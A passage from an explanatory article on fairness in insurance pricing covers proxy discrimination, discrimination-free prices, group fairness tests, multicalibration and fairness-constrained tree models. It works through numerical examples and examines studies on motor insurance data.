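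GLMs can also discriminate by proxy. In the simulated health portfolio of 100,000 customers, 80% of smokers were women, and only women aged 20 to 40 had birth-related costs. Lindholm and colleagues fitted neural networks and GLMs without sex, and both overcharged smokers for births. The proxy, smoking, was a single factor, so a GLM could use it as easily as a network. The comparison does not measure which kind of model discriminates more in real portfolios, which will depend on whether the proxies are single factors or combinations of factors.

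New kinds of data may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Some insurers could soon use models trained on outside text, images or maps, which turn an address or a document into a list of numbers called an embedding. According to *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), this outside training may make protected characteristics easier to infer from the embedding. The final pricing model may also combine the embedding with other factors to form a proxy for a protected characteristic, so checking the embedding alone is not enough.

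### Why the correction needs protected data

An insurer has to know how a protected characteristic relates to cost in order to remove its influence. Suppose both groups cost €120 in class x1 and €360 in class x2. The unawareness prices would be the same as before, but they would contain no proxy discrimination, because group membership would be unrelated to cost within each class. Without data on group membership, the insurer cannot tell this portfolio from the original one.

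Such data is easy to collect for sex but much harder for religion or sexual orientation. Lindholm and colleagues expect customers to find the questions intrusive, and some might answer untruthfully. Collecting the data may also be open to legal challenge. An insurer could instead guess ethnicity from other information, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites research in which inferred race distorted assessments of fairness.

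The data must also cover every combination of permitted and protected features. No man has "girls' college degree" as his recorded education, so the insurer cannot estimate what such a man would cost. It can drop the factor, merge categories or assume that sex has the same percentage effect at every level of education, which it cannot check with any data. Rare combinations cause a milder form of the same problem. In the two-class example, members of group A make up only 20% of x1 but account for half the weight in its discrimination-free price, so an error in their estimated cost changes the price for everyone in the class.

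*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for insurers that know the protected characteristic of only some customers. A neural network uses only permitted features to predict a separate claims cost for each group. When a customer's group is known, training compares the customer's claims with the prediction for that group. The network also learns to estimate the probability that a customer belongs to each group. Weighting the predicted costs by these probabilities gives an unawareness price, which allows customers whose group is unknown to contribute to the fit as well.

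In the two-class example, the average cost in x1, calculated from everyone's claims, is €120. If a sample shows that group A makes up 20% of the class and costs €100 more than group B, then B must cost €100 and A €200. The sample is needed only for the group shares and the cost difference, because the average comes from the full portfolio.

On synthetic data, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one when the protected data were complete. When some were missing, it did much better than an ordinary network fitted only to the complete records, whether or not the data were missing at random, and its advantage grew as more were missing. Real customers who refuse to state their ethnicity may differ from the rest in ways the simulation did not include. The method also requires the insurer to train a model to predict people's ethnicity in order to stop its prices from implicitly relying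 on such predictions.

### The causal reading and its critics

The discrimination-free price has a causal interpretation when P*(d) is each group's share of the portfolio. Suppose that the protected characteristic affects both the permitted features and claims, that the permitted features also affect claims, and that nothing else links the three. Then

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ μ(x, d) P(d).

The notation do(X = x) means setting the features to x by intervention, rather than observing people who already have them. In the example, the average customer would cost €150 if the insurer could move the whole portfolio into x1, and €300 if it could move everyone into x2. Being in x2 rather than x1 therefore adds €150 on average. The €240 difference between the unawareness prices also reflects who lives in x1 and x2.

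This reading fails if something unrecorded affects both the class and the claims. For example, people who commute long distances may tend to live in x2 and have more accidents because they drive more. Someone else who moved there would then have lower expected claims than the formula implies. Lindholm and colleagues accept that such cases undermine the causal interpretation, but note that the price still meets their definition, which requires only that the tariff does not use x to infer d.

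A deeper objection arises when a protected trait affects a permitted factor. Suppose landlords in the safer area, x1, turn away members of group A, so most of the group lives in x2. The discrimination-free tariff still charges twice as much in x2, and group A pays an average of €288 against €192 for group B. Critics can reasonably say that the tariff passes on the landlords' discrimination. Defenders can reply that anyone living in x2 costs the insurer twice as much as they would in x1, and that members of group B in x2 pay the higher price too. The formula cannot resolve this disagreement, because the list of permitted factors is one of its inputs. If the objection succeeds, the remedy is to restrict the use of postcode, and changing how the insurer averages over groups will not help. Other researchers, including Côté, Côté and Charpentier, define proxy discrimination in terms of such causal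 paths.

Even a permitted measurement can mean different things in different groups. Men and women naturally have different waist-to-hip ratios, so the same ratio may indicate good health in one sex and poor health in the other. Drawing on European Commission guidelines, Lindholm and colleagues note that an insurer may need to put such measurements on a comparable scale before using them.

The choice of weights is also disputable. Any fixed P*(d) removes the inference, but different weights can change premiums a lot. In the simulated health portfolio, putting all the weight on men would remove birth-related costs from the tariff. With the portfolio's 45% weight on women, everyone aged 20 to 40, including men, pays 45% of a woman's expected birth costs. The causal argument supports using the portfolio's shares as weights, but these usually break balance, and the weights that restore it no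 longer have the causal meaning. Two insurers with different customers would also use different weights, so they could quote the same person different prices that both count as discrimination-free.

### Measuring proxy discrimination

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes that permitted factors that predict the protected characteristic well establish only the potential for proxy discrimination. In the two-class example, class predicts group correctly 80% of the time, and would do so even if both groups cost the same. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) likewise distinguishes the information that rating classes contain about a group from the effect of the premiums on that group.

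A second test in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* fits a regression with and without the protected characteristic and compares the coefficients. Here the multiplier for x2 would fall from 3 to 2.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, propose a measure that works for any set of prices, even if nobody outside the insurer knows how it calculated them. They first define which prices are free of proxy discrimination. These are all prices of the form

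c + Σ v_d μ(x, d),

where c is a constant and the weights v_d are not negative, add up to at most 1 and do not depend on x. The constant is there because a flat price cannot discriminate by proxy, so a mixture of a flat price and a discrimination-free price should also qualify. The measure, PD, is the average squared distance from the actual price π to the nearest price of this form, divided by the variance of π:

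PD(π) = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ v_d μ(X, d))²] / Var(π(X)).

PD runs from 0, for no proxy discrimination, to 1. For the unawareness prices of €120 and €360, the nearest qualifying prices are €140 and €340, which charge everyone group A's price minus €60. The distance is €20 in each class, so PD is 400/14,400, or 2.8%. For unawareness prices, the paper also allows a stricter version with no constant and weights that add up to 1. The nearest prices are then €168 and €336, and PD is 10%. Readers therefore need to know which version produced a reported PD.

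Loadings also distort PD. If the insurer adds 20% to every unawareness price, PD in the example rises from 2.8% to 9.3%, although the ratio between the two prices stays the same. The paper lists insensitivity to such rescaling as a property of PD, but the limit on the weights prevents PD from having it. In one of the paper's own examples, one price is a rescaled version of another, plus a constant, and the two have PD values of 4/9 and 1/4. An auditor should therefore remove loadings before calculating PD.

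### Ethnicity in a real motor portfolio

Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to comprehensive motor policies from a large multinational insurer, with 41,608 claims in about 165,500 years of exposure. The policies date from around the turn of the century. The insurer recorded ethnicity to monitor who was buying cover and did not use it in pricing. The paper does not name the five groups or most of the rating factors. Group 1 had 0.36 claims per year of exposure, while the other four each had between 0.23 and 0.26.

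The prices came from neural networks. The last column shows how much of the variation in price lies between the ethnic groups' averages.

| Price | PD | Variance between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 0.92% | 8.9% |
| Unawareness | 0.28% | 6.4% |
| Discrimination-free | 0% | 5.3% |

A PD of 0.28% means that prices typically differ from those free of proxy discrimination by about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. Lindholm and colleagues call this a small part of the total variation, since vehicle and age have strong effects of their own, but they judge it material after comparing it with deliberate distortions of the model. Proxy discrimination also varies widely between customers, which the portfolio figure doesn't show. It was highest in group 1, with a sharp peak among drivers aged around 20.

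The paper then divides PD among the rating factors. Much of it comes from a disguised factor with five levels. The third level contains 17.1% of group 1 but no more than 1.8% of any other group. Group 1 accounts for under 9% of the portfolio's exposure, but the paper's figures imply that it makes up roughly two thirds of the third level. Some group 1 members in that level were charged for up to 0.06 more claims a year than they would have been under the nearest qualifying price. The portfolio averaged 0.25 claims a year.

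Removing the worst factor might not solve the problem, because other factors can then act as proxies in its place. Two other factors had negative contributions, meaning they reduced proxy discrimination. The results come from a single old portfolio and depend on the networks' estimates of each group's costs, which are less certain for small groups. They still show that a tariff can have almost no proxy discrimination overall while overcharging a few thousand identifiable people.

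### Prices that do not react to a protected trait

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, use a different definition. They call a price discrimination-insensitive if its sensitivity to a small percentage shift in the values of the protected characteristic is zero. To find such a price, they reweight the possible outcomes for customers with features x. Among the reweightings that make the sensitivity zero, they choose the one closest to the real probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

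To avoid cross-subsidies, Miao and Pesenti add the condition that the expected claims of customers with features x must stay the same. This condition keeps the tariff in balance, but it also fixes the pure premium at E[Y | X = x], the unawareness price. In the two-class example, the pure premiums would remain €120 and €360, with all their proxy discrimination. The method can change only the part of a price that depends on more than the average, such as a loading for the worst 10% of outcomes. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination, as Lindholm and colleagues define it, to future research.

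The definition is also awkward for categories such as sex, because a percentage change requires numbers. The paper's main example codes women as −1 and men as +1, so zero sensitivity roughly means giving the two sexes equal weight. If the codes were 0 and 1, the sensitivity could be zero only if the sex coded 1 had no weight. Miao and Pesenti acknowledge that such codes are often arbitrary, but the choice of codes changes the price.

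With several protected characteristics, there may be no reweighting that makes the price insensitive to all of them at once. In that case, Miao and Pesenti find a separate reweighting for each characteristic and merge them by a weighted geometric average, adjusted to keep expected claims the same. The resulting price is only approximately insensitive to each characteristic.

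## Which statistical test of fairness between groups suits insurance?

After the insurer has removed proxy discrimination and restored balance in the two-class example, group A still pays €288 on average and group B €192. Whether this difference is unfair depends on what should be equal between the groups. Machine-learning researchers have developed three main tests, mostly for yes-or-no decisions such as granting parole. The table shows them adapted to a premium π, a claims cost Y and a protected group D.

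| Test | Other names | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Independence | π has the same distribution in every group |
| Separation | Equalized odds | π has the same distribution in every group among people with the same claims Y |
| Sufficiency | Predictive parity | Y has the same distribution in every group among people who pay the same premium π |

Parole decisions and their outcomes have only two values each, so separation and sufficiency can be tested by comparing error rates. Premiums and claims can take many values, so the same tests must compare whole distributions, which is much more demanding. Weaker versions compare only averages. Mean sufficiency, for example, requires the expected claim, E[Y | π, D], to be the same in every group D at each premium π.

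### One tariff, three tests

The corrected tariff charges €160 in class x1 and €320 in class x2. Suppose every claim costs €1,000 and nobody claims more than once a year, so an expected cost of €200 means a 20% chance of a claim.

| Test | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Average premium | €288 | €192 |
| Separation | Average premium of people with a claim | €302 | €213 |
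| Separation | Average premium of people without a claim | €280 | €189 |
| Sufficiency | Average claims of people who pay €160 | €200 | €100 |
| Sufficiency | Average claims of people who pay €320 | €400 | €200 |

The tariff fails all three tests, but which group is worse off depends on the test. Under parity and separation, it is group A, whose members pay more. Under sufficiency, it is group B, whose members get half as much in expected claims for the same premium.

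No other tariff could pass both parity and sufficiency here. If a tariff passes both, then

P(Y ≤ y | D) = E[P(Y ≤ y | π, D) | D] = E[P(Y ≤ y | π) | D] = E[P(Y ≤ y | π)] = P(Y ≤ y).

The first step averages over the premiums that members of a group pay. The second uses sufficiency to drop D from the inner probability, and the third uses parity to drop it from the average. Claims must therefore have the same distribution in every group. If the tariff has only mean sufficiency, the same steps show that average claims must be equal. Average claims are €360 in group A and €120 in group B, so the insurer has to choose between parity and sufficiency. A flat price of €240 passes parity but fails sufficiency. Charging everyone their best-estimate price fails parity but passes sufficiency, because the only price that both groups pay is €200, and the members who pay it have average claims of €200 in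 each group.

### Does the failure count against the price or the tests?

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, gave an example in which expected claims equal a permitted feature, X₁. A second permitted feature, X₂, affects only how widely claims vary around that average. The protected characteristic has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂, but it does not help predict claims once both features are known. X₁ therefore seems the obvious price. It involves no proxy discrimination, yet it fails all three tests. Lindholm and colleagues called this puzzling and invited feedback.

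In this example, sufficiency fails only because the protected characteristic reveals X₂, and hence how variable a person's claims are. Among people who pay the same premium, average claims do not depend on the group, so the price passes mean sufficiency. The example is therefore a good reason not to apply full sufficiency to a pure premium, which is only an average. The 2022 paper suggested looking for weaker tests of this kind.

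The disagreement over parity is harder to settle. Lindholm and colleagues argued that parity would force this insurer to charge everyone the same price, while a competitor whose customers showed no correlation between X₁ and the protected characteristic could keep using X₁. The first point is overstated because the insurer could base its prices on 0.9X₁ − 0.1X₂, which is independent of the protected characteristic. But customers would then pay more or less because of X₂, which has no effect on their expected claims.

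Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) generalize the argument in *What is fair?* by considering two portfolios that differ only in how the permitted features relate to the protected characteristic. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it charges the same prices in both. Demographic parity can hold in one portfolio and fail in the other, so avoiding proxy discrimination does not guarantee parity.

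Parity does not rule out proxy discrimination either. In one of the 2024 examples, expected cost is 2X₁ − 3D, where D is a protected characteristic measured on a scale. X₂ has no effect on cost but correlates with D. The unawareness price is X₁ − X₂, which includes X₂ only because it helps predict D. This price is independent of D because X₁ and X₂ are equally correlated with D and the correlations cancel. It therefore passes parity, although part of every customer's price comes from inferring D. In another example, a price that uses the protected characteristic directly passes all three tests.

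These examples show that an insurer cannot use group tests to check for proxy discrimination. Differences between groups may still be harmful, because a disadvantaged group can pay much more even under a tariff that avoids proxy discrimination.

### The argument for sufficiency

In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) defend mean sufficiency, which requires that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims in every group. They compare people by premium because nobody can observe a person's true expected cost. If men and women each pay $800 a year but the men's expected claims are twice the women's, Baumann and Loi liken the insurer to a baker who gives men twice as much bread for the same money. The bread stands for insurance cover, which they measure by expected claims.

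They reject parity because it conflicts with the old principle of treating like cases alike. Suppose one group has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, and another has one low-risk member and two high-risk members. If people with the same risk pay the same price, the groups' average premiums are equal only if low-risk and high-risk members also pay the same. Parity would then require community rating, which a private insurer in a competitive market cannot sustain if low-risk customers are free to leave.

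Separation is of little use to insurers because it compares people who turned out to have the same claims, and insurance exists to share the luck of who has a claim. Even perfect prices would fail the test. If everyone in the two-class example paid exactly their expected cost, people with a claim would have paid an average of €378 in group A and €133 in group B. It would make more sense to compare people with the same expected cost, but nobody can observe expected cost.

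Baumann and Loi tried their test on the French motor data, using vehicle age as a stand-in for a sensitive feature. They fitted a GLM without vehicle age and compared owners of cars under ten years old with owners of older cars. At the same premium, owners of newer cars had significantly lower claims. Adding vehicle age to the model removed this difference and slightly improved the Poisson deviance, from 0.59 to 0.58. They caution that other data may not give the same result. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the framework has also been used to audit insurance products sold in Switzerland.

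The test compares groups only at premiums that both pay, which is a serious gap. If an insurer charged everyone in group A €500 and everyone in group B €100, the groups would share no premium and there would be nothing to compare, although group A would pay €140 more than it costs. Doubling every premium would not change the result either. A tariff can even pass when individual prices are wrong, if the errors cancel out within each group.

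Baumann and Loi also limit their argument to private insurance that provides only chance solidarity. They accept that low-risk people may owe a subsidy to people who are not responsible for their high risk.

### When differences in risk come from past injustice

That concession still allows a case for parity. In the earlier example, landlords in x1 turn away members of group A. The group's average cost would fall from €360 to €240 if its members lived where group B lives. A tariff that passes sufficiency reflects the €360 cost as it stands, but defenders of parity see the extra risk as part of the injustice.

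Better data can make this problem harder to see. With enough data from a sensor in the car, ethnicity might add nothing to the prediction of claims. The best-estimate price would then be free of proxy discrimination and would pass mean sufficiency. But as Lindholm and colleagues point out, a habit such as driving at night may reflect how a society treats a racial group, for instance by restricting that group's choice of jobs and homes. An insurer that checked only for proxy discrimination and sufficiency would find nothing wrong, while a parity test would still show the group paying more.

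However, parity is a blunt remedy. If prices in the two-class example may depend only on class, only the flat price of €240 satisfies it. In x1, members of group B would then pay €140 more than they cost, whether or not they had gained from the landlords' behaviour, and members of group A would pay €40 more than they cost. In a voluntary market, many people in x1 would have reason to leave. Parity would also remove the whole difference between the groups, including the €120 that would remain if both lived in the same places. Removing that €120 would need a separate justification.

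The case for parity is therefore strongest where insurance is compulsory and there is good evidence that injustice caused the difference in risk. Lindholm and colleagues reject parity as a general requirement for insurers, but they recommend monitoring differences between groups and investigating their sources.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration closes the gap in the sufficiency test. It requires

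E[Y | π = p, D = d] = p for every premium p and every group d.

Multicalibration requires premiums and claims to balance within each group at each price. The tariff that charges group A €500 and group B €100 fails, because group A costs only €360. A tariff is multicalibrated exactly when it satisfies both autocalibration and mean sufficiency. Since premiums and claims balance at every price, each group's total premiums must also match its total claims, so group A would have to pay €360 on average and group B €120.

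An actuary can make any tariff multicalibrated by replacing each premium with the average claims of people in the same group who pay that premium. Denuit and colleagues prove that this exact correction never raises expected deviance, and that the corrected premiums predict claims at least as well as premiums corrected for autocalibration alone.

With real data, some groups are too small for reliable averages at every price. The 2026 paper therefore proposes a gradual correction:

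1. Sort policies into ten bands by premium.
2. In each band, calculate claims minus premiums per year of exposure, both for each group and for the whole band.
3. Move each group's figure towards the band's figure. The group's own figure gets the weight z = w/(w + c), where w is its exposure in the band and c is a constant chosen by the actuary.
4. Add a fifth of the result to the premiums of that group in that band.
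5. Form new bands and repeat until the next step would change no group's average premium in any band by more than 1%.

Suppose a group has 1,000 years of exposure in a band and makes 0.030 more claims per year of exposure than its premiums cover, and that the figure for the whole band is 0.010. If c is 1,000, z is 0.5 and the adjusted gap is 0.020. The group's premiums rise by a fifth of that, or 0.004. With only 100 years of exposure, they would rise by about 0.0024.

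The stopping rule can leave a small group badly mispriced. If a band balances overall and a group has z = 0.1, the procedure can stop while that group's claims still differ from its premiums by up to 50%. The rule limits the influence of chance, but small minorities are often the groups an insurer is most concerned about. The insurer should therefore report the remaining gaps with their margins of error.

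Denuit and colleagues tested the method on 677,991 French motor policies, again using vehicle age as the sensitive feature. They fitted a baseline GAM to 60% of the policies and measured deviance on a test set of 20%. They grouped vehicles into three age bands in one experiment and used exact age in the other. The one-step methods estimate the average claims directly, without repeated small corrections.

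| Premium | Deviance, three age bands | Gini, three age bands | Deviance, exact age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36,311 | 0.578 | 36,311 |
| Autocalibrated, gradual | 33,883 | 0.724 | 33,793 |
| Autocalibrated, one step | 33,912 | 0.722 | 33,799 |
| Multicalibrated, gradual | 33,780 | 0.688 | 33,782 |
| Multicalibrated, one step | 33,809 | 0.694 | 33,815 |

Autocalibration accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With three age bands, multicalibration reduces deviance by a further 103, or 0.3%. With exact age, the gradual method reduces it by only 11, and the one-step method does slightly worse than autocalibration. The study used a single split of the data, so differences this small could be due to chance. The better evidence for multicalibration is that it largely removed the differences between vehicle ages at the same premium without clearly reducing accuracy.

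The baseline looks unusually poor. In Wüthrich's comparison on nearly the same policies, replacing a GLM with boosted trees reduced deviance by only 2.3%, whereas here recalibration alone reduced it by 6.7%. The paper lists vehicle age among the baseline's rating factors but later says the baseline does not use it. If the baseline did use it, recalibration should have had little left to correct.

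The Gini figures are even harder to explain. The usual index depends only on rank, and the one-step autocalibration with three age bands uses isotonic regression, which changes ranks only by creating ties. Ties might change the index slightly, but they cannot plausibly raise it from 0.578 to 0.722. The paper's Gini coefficient, for which it gives no formula, must either measure something other than rank or contain an error, so the column is not evidence that recalibration improves the ranking of risks.

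Multicalibration normally makes the price depend on the sensitive feature. Applied to the €160 and €320 tariff, it would change the prices to €200 in x1 and €400 in x2 for group A, and to €100 and €200 for group B. These are the best-estimate prices, so the correction would bring back direct discrimination. Denuit and colleagues prove that the corrected price is independent of a banned feature only if the original price already had mean sufficiency. Insurers in the EU therefore cannot use the method for sex. Denuit and colleagues intend it for sensitive features that insurers may lawfully use, which can include health or disability.

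They also suggest applying it to a rating factor that correlates with sex, or to a prediction of each customer's sex from the permitted factors. Applying it to the prediction would make premiums match claims among people whose data suggest they are men. The unawareness price already does this, but it contains proxy discrimination.

### Classes, pooling and transfers

Group tests measure the fairness of a finished tariff but do not identify which part of it to change. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, October 2026) separates three decisions an insurer makes: which customers share a tariff class, how to pool their expected costs into one price, and how much money to transfer between classes.

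The paper measures how much the classes reveal about protected groups by comparing the mix of groups in each class with the mix in the whole portfolio. This measure, Γ, is zero if every class has the same mix. With two groups of equal size, its maximum is 1. The paper also measures the pricing error, the average squared difference between a customer's premium and expected cost. It illustrates the results with a numerical motor-insurance study, but the two-class portfolio, whose customers have expected costs of €100, €200 or €400, is small enough to check by hand. For each set of classes, the table uses the class prices that minimize the error.

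| Tariff classes | Γ | Average squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each expected cost | 0.80 | 0 | €0 |
| €100 and €200 merged | 0.67 | 1,333 | €37 |
| €200 and €400 merged | 0.67 | 5,333 | €73 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.36 | 4,000 | €63 |
| Everyone together | 0 | 18,400 | €136 |

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich prove that no set of classes can have a lower Γ than the first row and still charge everyone their expected cost. That minimum is zero only if expected cost is independent of the protected group. Below the minimum, some error is unavoidable. If the fairness rule applies to the insurer's own portfolio, the average squared error is at least

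(δ²/4) × (minimum Γ − actual Γ),

where δ is the smallest difference between two levels of expected cost. For classes x1 and x2, the formula gives a lower bound of 1,100, well below the actual error of 4,000.

Merging two classes never increases Γ. The two mergers in the table reduce it by the same amount, but merging €200 with €400 causes four times as much error as merging €100 with €200. An insurer should therefore look for classes with similar costs and different mixes of groups. To form the classes in the first three rows, the insurer must know each customer's protected group, because €200 is the cost of group A in x1 and of group B in x2. The framework permits such classes unless the insurer rules them out separately.

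Pooling also moves money between groups. If the insurer prices classes x1 and x2 at their average costs of €120 and €360, members of group A pay on average €48 less than they cost, and members of group B pay €48 more. The insurer could use transfers between the classes to make each group cover its own claims, which multicalibration also requires, but it would have to charge €40 in x1 and €440 in x2. The average squared error would rise from 4,000 to 10,400, and members of group A in x1 would pay €40 for cover that costs €200.

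The more alike the classes are in their mix of groups, the more extreme the class prices needed for this correction. Suppose two groups of equal size cost €100 and €300 per person, and two equally large classes have mixes of 55% to 45% and 45% to 55%. A formula in the paper implies that the insurer would need to charge members of one class €1,200 each and pay members of the other €800 each. A rule that makes tariff classes reveal little about protected groups therefore makes it hard to correct group averages through class prices.

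A regulator cannot determine from Γ alone how much error is required to balance every group. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich construct portfolios with three protected groups in which Γ stays at 1/24 while this error grows without limit. The error also depends on which groups share which classes.

### Fairness in one portfolio or in the whole market

The same tariff can pass a group test at one insurer and fail it at another. The prices of €160 and €320 fail parity in the two-class portfolio, but they would pass at an insurer whose groups were evenly spread across the two classes. Lindholm and colleagues raised this objection to parity in 2022 and 2024, because it would be hard to explain to customers why one company could use a factor and another could not.

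Parity at every insurer does not guarantee parity in the market either. Suppose one insurer charges everyone €300, and 80 of its 100 customers belong to group A. Another charges everyone €150, and 80 of its 100 customers belong to group B. Both insurers achieve parity because each charges all its customers the same price. Across the two insurers, however, group A pays €270 on average and group B pays €180.

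Multicalibration carries over from individual insurers to the whole market. If members of group A who pay €200 have average claims of €200 at every insurer, they also do across the market. But this covers only people who are already insured. Suppose a €200 tariff class combines people who cost €100 with people who cost €300, and the insurer's customers from group A are split evenly between them. If three quarters of group A applicants are in the €300 group, applicants from group A will cost €250 on average but pay €200.

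Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich let an insurer judge accuracy on its current portfolio and fairness on a different population, such as prospective customers. They cite a 2026 study by Côté and colleagues on how fairness corrections behave when an insurer's customers don't represent the population that matters. The choice of population also affects whether surcharges cover rebates. A €10 surcharge on one class pays for a €10 rebate on another if the two classes are equally large. If 60% of new customers join the class with the rebate, the insurer loses an average of €2 per new customer.

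## Can tree-based and other machine-learning tariffs be built to meet fairness requirements?

An insurer can remove proxy discrimination from a machine-learning tariff, or bring the tariff close to demographic parity, by changing the data, the training or the finished prices. Some methods for parity need each new customer's protected characteristic to produce a quote. EU law rules this out for sex, because two people who differ only in sex would get different prices. Other methods use the characteristic only during fitting, but they can reduce accuracy more or offer weaker guarantees.

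### How unconstrained models compare

Early comparisons between tree-based tariffs and GLMs covered accuracy and economic value. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans* (2021) found that boosted trees outperformed GLMs on Belgian motor data. Israni and colleagues later compared six models on two French motor data sets, one with 678,013 liability policies and the other with 64,515 comprehensive policies. They also tested the prices for fairness between men and women. The models were a GLM, two variants that shrink the GLM's coefficients to limit overfitting (LASSO and elastic net), a random forest, and two boosting programs (GBM and XGBoost). The simulated contest between insurers described earlier came from the same study.

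On the liability policies, XGBoost predicted claim frequency best, but no model beat the GLM on claim severity. Both boosting programs beat the GLM on frequency and severity for the comprehensive policies.

The study also tested whether each model could identify customers that the GLM had mispriced. It sorted the test policies by the ratio of the model's premium to the GLM's and checked whether claims followed the same order. A score of zero means that the model identified no mispricing by the GLM. The table shows these scores for models that predict frequency and severity separately. It also shows the gap between men's and women's premiums on the comprehensive policies when sex is not a pricing input. This gap is the average difference in premium between men and women at the same rank, such as the median man and the median woman.

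| Model | Score against GLM, liability | Score against GLM, comprehensive | Gap between sexes, frequency × severity | Gap between sexes, total cost predicted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | – | – | €20.0 | €20.2 |
| LASSO | 2.5 | 1.6 | €19.3 | €20.2 |
| Elastic net | 2.5 | 1.9 | €19.3 | €20.2 |
| Random forest | 14.4 | 10.7 | €18.3 | €20.2 |
| GBM | 12.0 | 12.9 | €20.3 | €18.3 |
| XGBoost | 17.5 | 9.6 | €19.1 | €15.5 |

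The scores have standard errors of about 1.3 for liability and 2.1 for comprehensive cover, so the gains from the tree-based models are clearly real, but those from LASSO and elastic net could be due to chance. The study still reports the liability gains from LASSO and elastic net as overwhelmingly significant, probably because it treats 250 resamples of the same test data as independent evidence.

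Boosted models can violate the balance property, so Israni and colleagues scaled each model's premiums to match total claims in the training data. On the test policies, every confidence interval for the remaining error included zero, but the intervals were wide. XGBoost's ran from −0.7% to 2.6% on the liability policies, and GBM's from −2.5% to 6.5% on the comprehensive ones.

Every model failed demographic parity. The study's totals imply that the comprehensive policies cost about €150 a year on average, so a €20 gap is around 13% of the average. Israni and colleagues conclude that XGBoost is fairer than the GLM on this test, but its advantage was clear only when it predicted total cost directly, and GBM had the largest gap of all when frequency and severity were modelled separately. A safer conclusion is that boosting did not noticeably widen the gap between the sexes in this portfolio.

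XGBoost also did better than the GLM when the study compared men and women with similar best-estimate prices. All the models had difficulty when the study compared the claims of men and women who paid similar premiums. Leaving out sex raised men's premiums above their best estimates and lowered women's below theirs, but the differences were smaller in the tree-based models.

### Changing the data before training

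The simplest method subtracts the average for the customer's group from each permitted feature. In one Belgian motor portfolio, vehicle power averages 80 for men and 69 for women, so a man whose car has a power of 100 and a woman whose car has a power of 89 both get a value of +20. A model trained on these differences cannot charge men more simply because they tend to drive more powerful cars.

Boonen and colleagues use this method and describe its predictions as gender-free once the model is in use. But the insurer needs the customer's sex for every quote to know whether to subtract 80 or 69. A man and a woman with identical cars would also pay different prices. The insurer could instead train on the differences and then subtract the same overall average from everybody when quoting. In a linear model, this gives exactly the discrimination-free price, but average premiums for men and women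 are no longer equal.

The method also removes only differences in averages. Power varies more among the Belgian men's cars than among the women's (standard deviations of 31 and 25), so an extreme value still suggests that the driver is a man, and a boosted model could use that information.

*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026) describes a more thorough method based on optimal transport, a mathematical way to turn one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It maps the features of both groups to a common distribution. Any model trained on the new features satisfies parity, because they contain no information about group membership. But the mapping differs between the groups, so the insurer also needs protected data when quoting with this method.

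Boonen and colleagues also test a method that changes the claims instead of the features. For each policy, it builds a comparison from people of the opposite sex with similar features. The model then learns from the average of the actual and comparison claims. In the two-class example, the average target becomes (€200 + €100)/2 = €150 for everyone in x1 and €300 for everyone in x2. These are the discrimination-free prices with equal weight on each group, and the insurer can quote them without knowing the customer's group. As before, they fall €15 short of average claims, so the insurer has to restore balance afterwards.

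This method depends on how good the comparisons are. It borrows from synthetic control, a technique for estimating the effect of an event such as a new law. In synthetic control, researchers use data from before the event to check how well the comparison matches. That check is not available here because a person's sex is normally fixed from birth, so there is no earlier data to use.

### Restricting how a tree splits

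DPTree, a method published in 2026, builds a regression tree using only splits that leave both sides with nearly the same mix of groups as the whole portfolio. A customer's leaf, and therefore their premium, then gives almost no information about their group.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women make 100 claims in a year, and there are three candidate questions for the tree's first split. The insurer allows a relative margin of 5%, so the share of men on each side must be between 57% and 63%.

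| Question | Drivers, yes / no | Share of men, yes / no | Claims per driver, yes / no | Reduction in deviance | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the car powerful? | 400 / 600 | 75% / 50% | 0.150 / 0.067 | 16.2 | No |
| Is the driver under 26? | 200 / 800 | 62% / 59.5% | 0.160 / 0.085 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Does the driver live in a city? | 500 / 500 | 59% / 61% | 0.110 / 0.090 | 1.0 | Yes |

An ordinary tree would split on vehicle power, because this reduces the deviance most. DPTree rejects that split and uses age instead, which reduces the deviance by only half as much. It then repeats the search within each age group, always comparing the share of men with the original 60%. With no margin, it would reject all three splits and give everyone the same premium.

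The restriction is stricter than EU guidelines, which let insurers use vehicle power, despite its correlation with sex, because vehicle power itself affects claims. The restriction can also rule out every useful split, as in the two-class example, where DPTree would have to charge everyone the flat price of €240.

In return, the insurer gets a tariff that does not need the customer's sex to set a premium. The premium in each leaf is still that leaf's average claims, so a DPTree balances exactly on the data used to fit it.

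DPForest averages many such trees, usually predicts better than one of them, and stays close to balance. But averaging weakens the guarantee of parity. Suppose that in the four-cell portfolio, group A makes up 80% of young urban and old rural drivers and 20% of the other two cells. A tree that splits on age and a tree that splits on region both satisfy parity, because half the drivers on each side of either split belong to group A. When the two trees are averaged, young urban drivers pay for 0.20 claims, old rural drivers for 0.10, and everyone else for 0.15. Both groups pay for 0.15 claims on average, but 80% of group A pays one of the two extreme prices, compared with 20% of group B.

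Parity can also disappear after the tariff goes on sale. If the new prices attract more women to one leaf and more men to another, the leaves no longer have the same proportion of women, and the insurer has to refit the trees.

### Training a network against an adversary

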